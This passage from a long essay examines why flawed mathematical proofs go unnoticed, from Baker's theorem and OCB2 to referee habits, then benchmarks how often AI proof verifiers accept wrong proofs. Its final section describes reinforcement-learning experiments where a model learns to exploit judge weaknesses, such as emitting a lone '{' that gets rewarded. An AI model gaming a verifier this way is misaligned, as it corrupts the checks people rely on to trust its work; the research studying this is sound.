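3. The image of the patch is also bounded, and its edge lies on the segment and the images of the two joining paths.
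4. These images are closed loops, one in G₁ and one in G₂. If they sit at opposite ends of the segment, like the weights of a dumb-bell, the area beside the segment is connected to infinity. The image of the patch includes part of that area, so it cannot be bounded, which is a contradiction.

In 2016 Julien Duval noticed a possibility other than the dumb-bell. A region without holes can curl most of the way round a point. If G₂ curls round z₁ and crosses the segment again, the loop in G₂ and part of the segment can enclose a bounded area, so the contradiction no longer follows.

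Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith showed that even the simple function f(z) = eᶻ + z has infinitely many separate regions of this kind. Each region has no holes, and the points that f sends into it form a connected set. Their regions are not completely invariant, so Baker's theorem may still be true, but proving it would require a different kind of argument.

Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith also found the same flaw in five later papers, published between 1975 and 2008. The mathematicians who wrote them knew the argument well enough to adapt it, but did so without noticing the missing case. Six publications of the argument therefore gave much less assurance than six independent proofs would have. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith identified one explicitly stated theorem, from 2008, that is false. They rescued five results that had relied on the flawed proofs, in one case by weakening some intermediate statements,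 but listed others as open.

*A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components* (2018) tried to supply the missing case. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith replied that this proof makes no essential use of what happens when the function is applied repeatedly, so it would also prove the general claim they had just refuted. Their counterexample to that claim was enough to reject the new proof without searching for its first wrong step.

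### When opponents look for flaws

Cryptographers build careers on breaking each other's schemes, while pure mathematicians seldom gain much from refuting a colleague. A cryptographic security proof typically shows that anyone who can break a scheme could also break a simpler component that people already trust. An attack that breaks the scheme but not the component is therefore a counterexample to the theorem.

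OCB2 encrypts a message and adds a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published its security proof in 2004. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one message and knows almost all of its content can forge another message that passes as genuine. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, traced the problem to a building block called XEX, which is secure only under certain restrictions that OCB2 does not always meet. A reader could have found the flaw by checking each use of XEX against the conditions of XEX's security theorem.

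Nobody published the flaw for 14 years, although Inoue and Minematsu say that researchers had studied OCB2 extensively and that people widely believed it secure because of its proofs. Attackers may have spent their time elsewhere because of the proof. Once the first attack appeared, others followed quickly. Inoue and Minematsu's attacks did not reveal the contents of messages, but by mid-November 2018 Iwata had shown how to recover them in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*. The successor, OCB3, has a smaller problem of the same kind. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* reports that OCB3's proof relies on an unstated condition, which can fail when the nonce, a number that should be different for each message, is too short.

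XCB, a disk encryption method, had a faulty security proof from 2007 until 2024, when two groups independently published the error within four days of each other. People had had an incentive to break XCB for 17 years, so something more specific probably drew both groups to it at that moment. Bernstein also cites a 2019 survey by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes of many flawed proofs in cryptography, where the flaws were often outright errors. The survey also covers the separate problem of people reading more into security theorems than the theorems prove.

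Bernstein's list gives no sign that cryptographers, who search for attacks, found errors sooner than other mathematicians did. It includes six flawed cryptographic papers with dates for both publication and correction. The errors in them lasted between 1 and 17 years, with a median of 11. For the list's seven other papers published since 1994 with both dates, the median is 8 years. Thirteen papers from one cryptographer's collection can't settle whether the search for attacks helped, and some of the correction dates are those of a formal retraction that may have come years after the error was discovered.

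## Why expert readers miss errors

Competent people had read most of the wrong proofs described so far, some of them closely, before anyone found the flaw. Interviews with referees, experiments and eye-tracking studies suggest that mathematicians are good at spotting an error in a step they examine, but that they examine only some of the steps in a long paper.

### What referees check

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and collected 100 technical referee reports. The interviewees said refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, though one said 50 hours was not unusual. Journals usually ask only one referee to check correctness because the work is so slow that many editors think a second report would waste a colleague's time.

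Most referees work out the structure of the argument, look for the steps they would not know how to do themselves, and study those instead of reading line by line. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, because "I know that this is where the action has to be". Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Referees also slow down when a lemma seems too strong, when a method seems too weak for the result, or when the level of detail suddenly drops. In Line Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen summarizes, referees similarly compared results with what they already knew and checked in detail mainly the ones that surprised them.

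This kind of reading exposes many gaps but few fatal errors. Usually, when a referee can't follow a step and asks for more detail, the author supplies it. Occasionally the author tries and finds that the step doesn't work. But referees ask about steps that look hard to them, so an error in a step that looks easy to both author and referee is likely to survive. One interviewee said that mistakes "have to be hidden somewhere, because at least the author cannot see them".

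Editors do not agree on how much a referee should check. In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) surveyed 27 editors and received 13 replies. Six editors wanted referees to check every proof in detail, and five wanted them to check only some. On average, the editors thought that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness, with 61% at top journals and 43% at middle-ranked ones. These are only a few people's impressions. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, whom Geist and colleagues quote, was more critical. He thought that most papers in most refereed journals "are not refereed", because the supposed referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right.

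Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree with each other. Mathematics journals rarely use two referees, so the team used one mathematics conference and seven in theoretical computer science, where papers also consist largely of proofs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the mathematics conference scored 0.78 and the others between 0.20 and 0.56. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. However, two referees who both skip the same false step will also agree, and Fukui cites later work by Benedikt Löwe, one of the three, showing that we cannot infer from agreement whether referees judge correctness reliably.

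### What readers do with a proof

People don't always describe their own reading habits accurately, so Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs. Three of the proofs had clear mistakes, and the mathematicians reliably rejected them. One was a supposed proof that every number with remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder, which is false for 9. Every mathematician rejected it, but only 55% of the students did.

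The eye movements suggest how the mathematicians did it. They spent 45% of their time on formulae, compared with 55% for the students, and moved their eyes between lines almost 50% more often, mostly between neighbouring lines. In the proof with the claim about remainders, the mathematicians went back and forth most where a line needed a reason that the proof did not give, and the gap between these lines and the others was larger for them than for the students. They were probably trying to supply the missing reasons. A reader can do this for every line of that nine-line proof, but hardly for every line of a 70-page paper in ten hours.

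Mathematicians say they read longer proofs for the main idea first. Keith Weber interviewed eight mathematicians for a 2008 study, and several said they read a proof through for its structure before going back for the details. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos later called these two activities "zooming out" and "zooming in". Zooming out means dividing a proof into a few large steps and checking whether those steps, if correct, prove the theorem. Of the mathematicians they surveyed, 92% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

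Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, looked for this skimming and did not find it. Ten mathematicians each read a research paper of their choice, between 4 and 53 pages long, as if they had to write a short review of it. None of them looked at the last third of the paper during the first third of the session. Perhaps mathematicians don't skim, but Inglis and Alcock also suggest that they may have been skimming for the whole session, and that line-by-line reading may be rare. This second explanation is plausible because the sessions lasted only 17 to 65 minutes, a fraction of the time a referee spends. Someone reading at that speed could judge whether the main steps fit together, but could easily miss an error in one short inference like Dulac's.

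Asking people to check a proof may not change how they read it. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) compared readers' eye movements when they were told to check a proof and when they were told to understand it, and found negligible differences. Eye movements don't show what a reader is thinking, so the readers may still have applied different standards for the two tasks.

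Mathematicians' standards differ. In the study of six short proofs, the twelve mathematicians split evenly over one proof, and five rejected another that earlier researchers had used as their example of a correct proof. Some objected to the style, while others asked which facts about the number e the author could assume. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger study, in which 109 research mathematicians judged a single argument in undergraduate calculus and again disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the argument valid, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

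*On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found less disagreement. The 94 mathematicians in the study disagreed about an argument from a picture and a computer-assisted one, but showed a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. This consensus does not show that they would catch an error in an ordinary proof. The disagreements are probably more about how much an author may leave out than about whether a plainly false step is false. They still affect which errors get through, because a tolerant referee accepts gaps that a stricter one would question.

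### The effect of a famous name

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether an author's reputation changes how convincing an argument seems. In their first experiment, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates rated three short arguments from 0% (not persuaded) to 100% (totally persuaded). For each argument, the researchers randomly chose which participants saw its source.

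Readers rated an informal argument about the digits of π roughly 8 percentage points higher when they knew that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had written it. Researchers rated an argument from a picture 17 points higher when it carried J. E. Littlewood's name. His name did not raise the ratings of students, many of whom had learned that a picture is never a proof. Naming the source of a textbook proof by induction did not make it more persuasive. A second experiment, with 71 mathematicians in the United States, replaced the induction proof with a harder one by George Pólya, and his name made no difference either. In a third, 214 mathematicians were told to use only the information in the argument, but the names of Gowers and Littlewood still raised their ratings.

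Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that a name influences readers only if they are still uncertain after reading the argument. A long paper that the referee has partly skipped leaves much more uncertainty than a short, complete proof, so reputation should matter more there, but the experiments did not include such a paper. The arguments also contained no planted errors, so the results show that a name can raise readers' confidence, but not how often it leads them to accept a wrong proof.

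Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that people read known authors less carefully, and an editor surveyed by Geist and colleagues listed a well-known author among the reasons why "almost nothing needs be checked". Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians short proofs with some steps missing, first as a colleague's work and then as a student's. Most accepted the colleague's version and were more critical of the same text from a student. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a student has to show that they know the missing step. But one participant admitted reading the colleague's proof assuming it "was going to be correct and good".

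### Cues that stand in for checking

Readers who do not check a step still need some reason to believe it. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that mathematicians sometimes become highly confident because of examples or authority, and sometimes read a proof without being fully convinced. Five cues for believing an unchecked step recur in these studies and in the historical cases. Each is real evidence but is unreliable in particular circumstances.

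Readers trust mathematicians whose earlier papers have held up, because they are less likely to be wrong and have a reputation to lose. The referees in Greiffenhagen's study trust authors only in their own areas and become more careful when an author moves to a new one. An author's record is a poor guide when an excellent mathematician does make an error, or when the author gives no argument at all, as in Gödel's remark about formulas with equality. One editor found it especially difficult to handle papers by very good mathematicians in which everyone believes the statements but the proof is wrong "in a really deep and subtle way". Voevodsky blamed trust in reputations for how long his own 1991 error lasted.

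An editor described referees who accept a step because the method is familiar and they "know from experience that this is a standard thing that's going to work". That is sensible if the referee also knows what the method requires and can see that the new problem qualifies. Kempe's readers had just seen a colour swap succeed, and had no obvious reason to ask whether a second swap would still work after the first. Baker's argument about regions without holes omitted a case, but it became familiar enough that other authors adapted it, with the same omission, in five later papers.

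**Fluent presentation.** Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, found that mathematicians and students rated an argument from a picture as significantly more persuasive when text described the picture. Smooth writing is probably weaker evidence that a proof is right than clumsy writing is that it is wrong. A sudden loss of detail may mean that the author was unsure, but an author who hasn't noticed a mistake writes the false step as confidently as the rest. Mathematicians also disagree about which proofs are precise. *As Thurston Says* describes a survey in which 112 mathematicians rated the qualities of one proof from a book of famously neat proofs. One group rated it highly for precision and beauty, while two others gave it low marks for both.

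Expert readers can miss errors in a proof when its conclusion is plausible. According to one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees, older referees who can see how to prove a lemma tend not to read the paper's proof of it. If they really can prove it, the lemma is true, but the written proof may still be wrong, and that matters when someone later reuses its method. Among the algebra papers in which Bergman reported no false result, 23% still had an error.

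**Agreement with examples.** The mathematicians in Weber's 2008 study sometimes accepted a step after trying an example or two instead of deducing it. Trying examples usually exposes a claim that fails often, such as the one about remainders on division by 4, but is likely to miss rare or peculiar exceptions, such as those to Grunwald's theorem and Walter's claim about simple groups.

The cues also tend to appear together, because good mathematicians usually write well, use established methods and try to prove things that are likely to be true. A paper that satisfies all five cues may therefore provide less assurance than five independent checks would.

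### The case for reading this way

The best-known defence of these habits is a 1979 essay by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. As Fukui summarizes it, mathematicians become confident in a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it, and formal derivation plays little part. William Thurston later argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that the reliability of mathematics does not come mainly from formal checking. On this account, a referee who skips half of a paper is only its first reader, and later readers will read parts that the referee skipped.

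Greiffenhagen's interviewees broadly agreed. They said that people usually discover a mistake when they try to use a result or prove it by another method, and that the author is often the one who finds it. One of them said that if something is wrong with an important paper, "it's found out quickly". Some philosophers think that readers can tolerate even the errors that remain. *Transferable and fixable proofs* observes that some acceptable proofs contain non-trivial mistakes, and argues for a standard of acceptance, corrigibility, that such proofs can meet.

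Checking every step of a long proof would take too much time. Geist and colleagues quote Thomas Hales on Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem in geometry, whose preprint runs to 1,728 pages. Hales would have felt fortunate to work through it in a year. If everyone had to do that before citing the theorem, few people would use it. Checking the steps that look most doubtful is a sensible way to spend ten hours, and this practice has produced a literature in which most heavily used theorems appear to be true.

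The defence is most convincing for false theorems that many people use, because one of their consequences will probably conflict with another result eventually. It is weaker for a bad proof of a true theorem, because the theorem can be used forever without producing a contradiction. Even a false lemma can be used for years without producing one, as happened with Voevodsky's paper on motivic cohomology, where it took step-by-step checking to expose the lemma.

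The interviewees' experience also cannot establish that readers find most of the errors that matter, because the interviewees know only about errors that someone found. Later scrutiny depends on having enough interested readers, and editors told Greiffenhagen that there were already "too many papers, not enough referees". A mistake in a paper that nobody studies can remain indefinitely.

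## What learned verifiers wrongly accept

Unlike human referees, who skip steps because they run short of time, a learned verifier can process every line of every proof, but it may still accept a false step. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving verifiers proofs that human experts or the proof checker Lean have already judged. Training a prover against a verifier can change which wrong proofs the verifier receives, so the error rates from these tests may not hold during training.

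### Building a verifier from graded proofs

To build the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof. A language model wrote proofs and revised them several times, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then gave each proof in a sample a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.

The verifier receives a problem and a proof, summarizes any flaws, and ends with a score. In training it earns

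1 − |its score − the experts' score|

as long as its answer has the required format. If the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

A verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns this reward in full, even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores became no more accurate. The meta-verifier reviews only the flaws the verifier lists, so it does not catch flaws the verifier misses.

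Other developers give an existing model a marking scheme. In *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point scheme for each problem, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded proofs against it during training. For an open research problem, nobody yet knows which steps such a scheme should list.

### Seven judges and 272 university problems

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models as judges of proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten undergraduate and early graduate subjects. A team of 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Two experts graded each problem's proofs where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The seven judges then graded the same proofs, using problem-specific marking schemes that the experts had refined.

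The experts gave the proofs an average score of 0.795, while GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 0.830, Gemini 3.0 Pro 0.855, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.878 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.901. The gaps were larger in some subjects, such as combinatorics, where Llama scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did and Qwen 0.30 higher. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the experts' scores by at most 0.20 in any subject, and Claude Opus 4.5 by at most 0.18. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 below the experts, probably because the experts accepted standard steps that these judges marked down for not being written out.

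A judge can have a pass rate close to the experts' and still make many mistakes. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest of the seven judges. But DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed. Out of 1,000 proofs, that would be about 128 wrong acceptances and 83 wrong rejections, which largely cancel out in its pass rate.

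Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter marking scheme that penalized using advanced theorems without proving them. The table compares the judges' verdicts under that scheme with the experts' original grades.

| Judge | Share accepted of the proofs experts failed | Share rejected of the proofs experts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
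| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

The stricter instructions made little difference. Under the ordinary scheme, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the failed proofs and Llama 74.8%.

Some of these acceptances are borderline, because a proof with one small, isolated error scored 0.75, which counted as a fail. But Gonzalez and colleagues report that many analysis proofs with that score contained a subtle but fatal gap, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence.

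One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it anyway, in one case by claiming that K[x, y], the polynomials in two variables over a field K, is a principal ideal domain. In a principal ideal domain, every ideal (a set closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the domain) consists of the multiples of one element. But no single element generates the ideal of polynomials in K[x, y] with no constant term, because it would have to divide both x and y. Only non-zero constants do, and the ideal contains none. The experts gave that proof 0. Nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs of the false statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro's evaluation described the argument as "mathematically sound and well-structured".

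The judges may have treated a statement as true because it was set as a problem, much as referees check less carefully when a result is plausible. Another problem was to prove an "if and only if" statement about networks, but one direction was false. When a model refuted that direction with a valid counterexample, DeepSeek-V3 took off a quarter of the marks because the answer did not prove the statement as given.

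A judge also overlooked a missing hypothesis. In one problem, the models had to construct the dual of a graph drawn in the plane. The dual has a vertex for each face of the original graph. It should also have as many faces as the original has vertices, but this holds only if the original is connected. For example, a graph with two vertices and no edges has one face, so its dual is a single vertex, which has one face instead of two. All five models left out this condition, and the experts gave each proof 0.5. A Claude judge praised one of these proofs and gave it 0.9.

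Other errors were in the scoring. GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several answers that contained only a copy of the problem and an error message, even though it wrote in its explanations that there was no proof. In the main tests, the judges had to give a score before explaining it, which might have encouraged these mistakes. But when Gonzalez and colleagues let judges write an analysis, the judges often described a serious flaw and still gave a generous score.

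Presentation seems to have had a small effect on scores. Qwen and Llama tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores, and it may arise because better proofs contain more notation.

### Wrong proofs with planted errors

Experts can disagree about whether a proof in prose is complete. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using proofs written in Lean. It contains 250 pairs of one correct and one wrong proof, with the wrong proofs divided equally among five kinds. Judges had to choose the correct proof from the text alone, without running Lean, and a pair counted only if the judge chose correctly in both orders of presentation. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

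| Kind of wrong proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | CompassJudger-14B | RISE-Judge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46% | 26% | 28% | 16% |
| Added comments defending the flawed reasoning | 52% | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| Python code instead of a Lean proof | 72% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| Mistakes typical of models, such as using the wrong assumption | 50% | 46% | 12% | 8% |
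| A long, sophisticated-looking argument | 60% | 36% | 2% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 59.8%. CompassJudger and RISE-Judge, models trained specifically to compare answers, almost always detected Python code, which takes no understanding of the proof, but scored far below chance on long wrong proofs. Across all five kinds, they chose the same proof in both orders for more than 70% of pairs, so the order is unlikely to explain those low scores, and they probably favored the longer argument.

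Claude did better on long wrong proofs than on proofs with one small change, so length does not mislead every judge. Its results may overstate its ability, because Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the planted errors. We also cannot tell how much the added comments mattered, because the judges did not see the same wrong proofs without them.

Skill at writing proofs did not carry over to judging them. The best of the models trained specifically to write Lean proofs scored 24.4%, about what tossing a coin would score. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that these models learned mainly from correct proofs and had little practice at finding mistakes.

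### Newer models on harder proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the first half of 2026 on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors from slips that are easy to fix. The team had discarded easy proofs and kept those on which repeated runs of a verifier disagreed. The error rates are therefore probably higher than for a typical batch, and we can't compare them directly with those in QEDBench.

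GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted 26.7% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21.1% of the valid ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results were similar, at 29.4% and 21.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 3.6% of the valid proofs but accepted 62.1% of the invalid ones. A developer choosing among these models would have to either accept many more invalid proofs or reject about a fifth of the valid ones.

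The models also rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when Kong and colleagues also required it to identify and explain the error correctly. When it wrongly rejected a valid proof, it had nearly always treated something minor, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error.

Kong and colleagues classified the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. Reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims, accounted for 74, incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps for 25, and unsupported assumptions or misapplied theorems for only one. Misapplied theorems may have been rare among the 888 proofs, so the low count doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is good at catching them.

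On the doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Verifiers may therefore improve as models get better at mathematics. But GPT-5.5 accepted many incomplete proofs from other models, even though it rarely left its own proofs incomplete.

### Errors from real papers

*K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that deliberately inserting errors into papers can produce mistakes that would not arise in practice. It adds that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since both may involve only a couple of symbols.

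Bianchi and colleagues ran a checker on AI papers, and it found 66.7% of the mathematical errors they had planted. It also found a real mistake in a published theorem about neural networks that process graphs. According to the theorem, different graphs always produce different outputs. The proof relies on the assumption that two graphs with the same pooled output must have the same set of end nodes, but pooling discards the information about which node produced which value.

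*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers whose authors later corrected or withdrew them. One, by Petersen and Tommasi, is about configuration spaces, the spaces of possible arrangements of points. They withdrew it because a gap in the arguments for two theorems invalidated most of the paper. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported problems only in Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect. An expert found that a mistake they described there did not exist.

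Models improved quickly on this collection. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) selected 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, with 29 errors in equations or proofs. It reports that the best earlier result was 21.1% and that a single request to a newer model would have caught more than half of the errors. But the corrections and withdrawal notices were public before SPOT appeared in May 2025, so a later model's training data could have included them. The improvement may reflect both better checking and prior knowledge of the errors.

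*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses preprints from 2023 to 2025 whose authors later reported fixing a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. These corrections are online, so newer models may have been trained on them. The test also counts any reported flaw that the author did not mention as a false alarm. Some of these flaws may be real errors the author never noticed, so the measured number of false alarms is an upper limit.

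The economist Alexis Akira Toda tested several models on four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed counterexamples, but no model found a true error without substantial human guidance. Toda notes that the models may have seen the corrections in training. That would normally make the errors easier to find, so the failures are more informative than successes would have been. Still, results on four papers chosen by one person don't show how well models do in general.

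Most of the errors in these collections were found within a few years, and many of the papers were preprints that other mathematicians may never have relied on. Famous cases such as Kempe's and Dulac's would not make a good test either, because models learn from many texts that describe the flaws. A better test would use long-accepted proofs whose flaws someone had found but not yet made public.

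### Accepting a proof only after several passes

A verifier may miss a flaw on one reading and find it on the next. Developers can therefore run the verifier several times and accept a proof only if every pass accepts it. Kong and colleagues used eight passes. In the searches that used the most compute, DeepSeekMath-V2 kept revising its proofs until all 64 passes accepted one or it had completed 16 rounds. Experts found that it had completely solved 20 problems from three competitions this way, so the rule can work well on contest problems.

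Running a verifier on the same proof several times helps more if its mistakes are independent from one pass to the next, as with the rounds of questions in an interactive proof. If one pass misses the flaw in a wrong proof 40% of the time, eight independent passes all miss it with probability 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%.

Now suppose instead that 10% of wrong proofs contain a flaw that no pass can see, and that a pass misses the flaw in each of the others one time in three. A single pass still misses 40% of the flaws, since 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4. But eight passes miss

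0.1 + 0.9 × (⅓)⁸ ≈ 10.01%

and no number of further passes can bring this below 10%. Someone who measured only the error rate of a single pass could not tell the two situations apart.

In Kong and colleagues' results, repeated passes often accepted the same invalid proofs. They trained their own verifier and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen in training. One pass accepted 23.0% of the invalid proofs, and the eight-pass rule still accepted 15.0%. If the passes' errors had been independent, the rule would have accepted fewer than one in 100,000.

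A single pass accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs, so if the eight passes had been independent, all eight would have accepted only about 19% of them. All eight actually accepted 79.4%, so the passes must have given nearly the same verdicts each time, on valid and invalid proofs alike. With only 94 proofs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the passes were clearly far from independent.

More passes might find some of the remaining flaws. If each pass has a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, eight passes will all miss it about 66% of the time, but 64 passes will all miss it only about 4% of the time. When eight passes all miss a flaw, we can't tell whether the verifier detects it rarely or never.

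Models from different companies can make the same mistake. Gonzalez and colleagues used judges from different companies, and nearly all of the judges accepted proofs of the same false algebra statement. Using several different models might still help, and they recommend combining judges.

Shared blind spots can also get into a verifier's own training data. In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts' grades with automatic ones. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues report that these grades agreed well with experts' judgements. But under this rule, a wrong proof becomes an example of a correct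 one if every analysis misses its flaw, and the next version of the verifier learns to accept it.

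## How training selects the flaws a verifier misses

A flaw that almost never appears in a prover's early proofs can become common if the reward comes from a learned verifier that misses it. Each time a proof with the flaw is rewarded, the prover becomes a little more likely to repeat it, so the next batch contains more flawed proofs and more of them are rewarded.

### Exposure

How soon a flaw spreads depends on how often the prover writes it and how often the verifier accepts it. The product of these two rates is the flaw's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of proofs in a training step gives the expected number of rewards for proofs with that flaw in that step.

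Suppose a prover writes 256 proofs per step and sometimes makes one of two mistakes.

| Flaw | Share of proofs with the flaw | Share of those the verifier accepts | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 |
| Misquoted theorem | 0.5% | 95% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.95 ≈ 1.2 |

Proofs that omit cases earn two and a half times as many rewards as proofs that misquote theorems, so training should reinforce omitted cases sooner. Someone who tested only the verifier would worry more about misquoted theorems, because the verifier almost always accepts them.

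This count treats every reward as equally valuable. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reward's value depends on how the rest of the group did. If a wrong proof is the only one of eight that the verifier accepts, its advantage is about 2.6. If the verifier accepts seven of the eight, each accepted proof has an advantage of only about 0.4. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, allow for this with a second score,

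p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where p is how often the prover writes the flaw, a is how often the verifier accepts it, and q is how often the verifier accepts the prover's work in general. If q is 20%, the omitted case still gains about twice as fast as the misquoted theorem. Once q passes about 48%, the misquoted theorem gains faster. Above 60%, training discourages omitted cases on average, because the verifier accepts them less often than the prover's other proofs. The same weakness in a verifier can therefore be harmless on easy problems and dangerous on hard ones.

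### An experiment with seven judges

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which weakness a model will exploit first. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems with whole-number answers. Its only reward came from a judge, a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The experiment covered 14 patterns of this kind.

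Without intervention, the model rarely wrote any of the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched one, so even a judge that accepted every match would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by first fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these with each pattern. They made three such starting models and rotated the percentages so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage. This let them vary how often the model wrote a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

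They then measured both rates, recorded each pattern's exposure, and trained for 300 steps with 256 responses per step. The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs with nothing planted. They counted a pattern as exploited if the share of test responses that used it, were wrong, and were accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-acceptance rate in only six of those runs and was the most frequent in only two. In five it was neither. Patterns with more exposure also took hold earlier, roughly in proportion, and none whose exposure started below 1.92 rewards per step took hold in any main run.

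Exposure had a smaller lead over the false-acceptance rate at predicting whether the model would exploit a pattern at all. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the false-acceptance rate alone scored 0.937. The judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing. For example, one judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%, but on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

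Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In twelve pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problem set, the model exploited the judge on the hard set in seven pairs and on the easy set in none. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the responses to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem. The two sets also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

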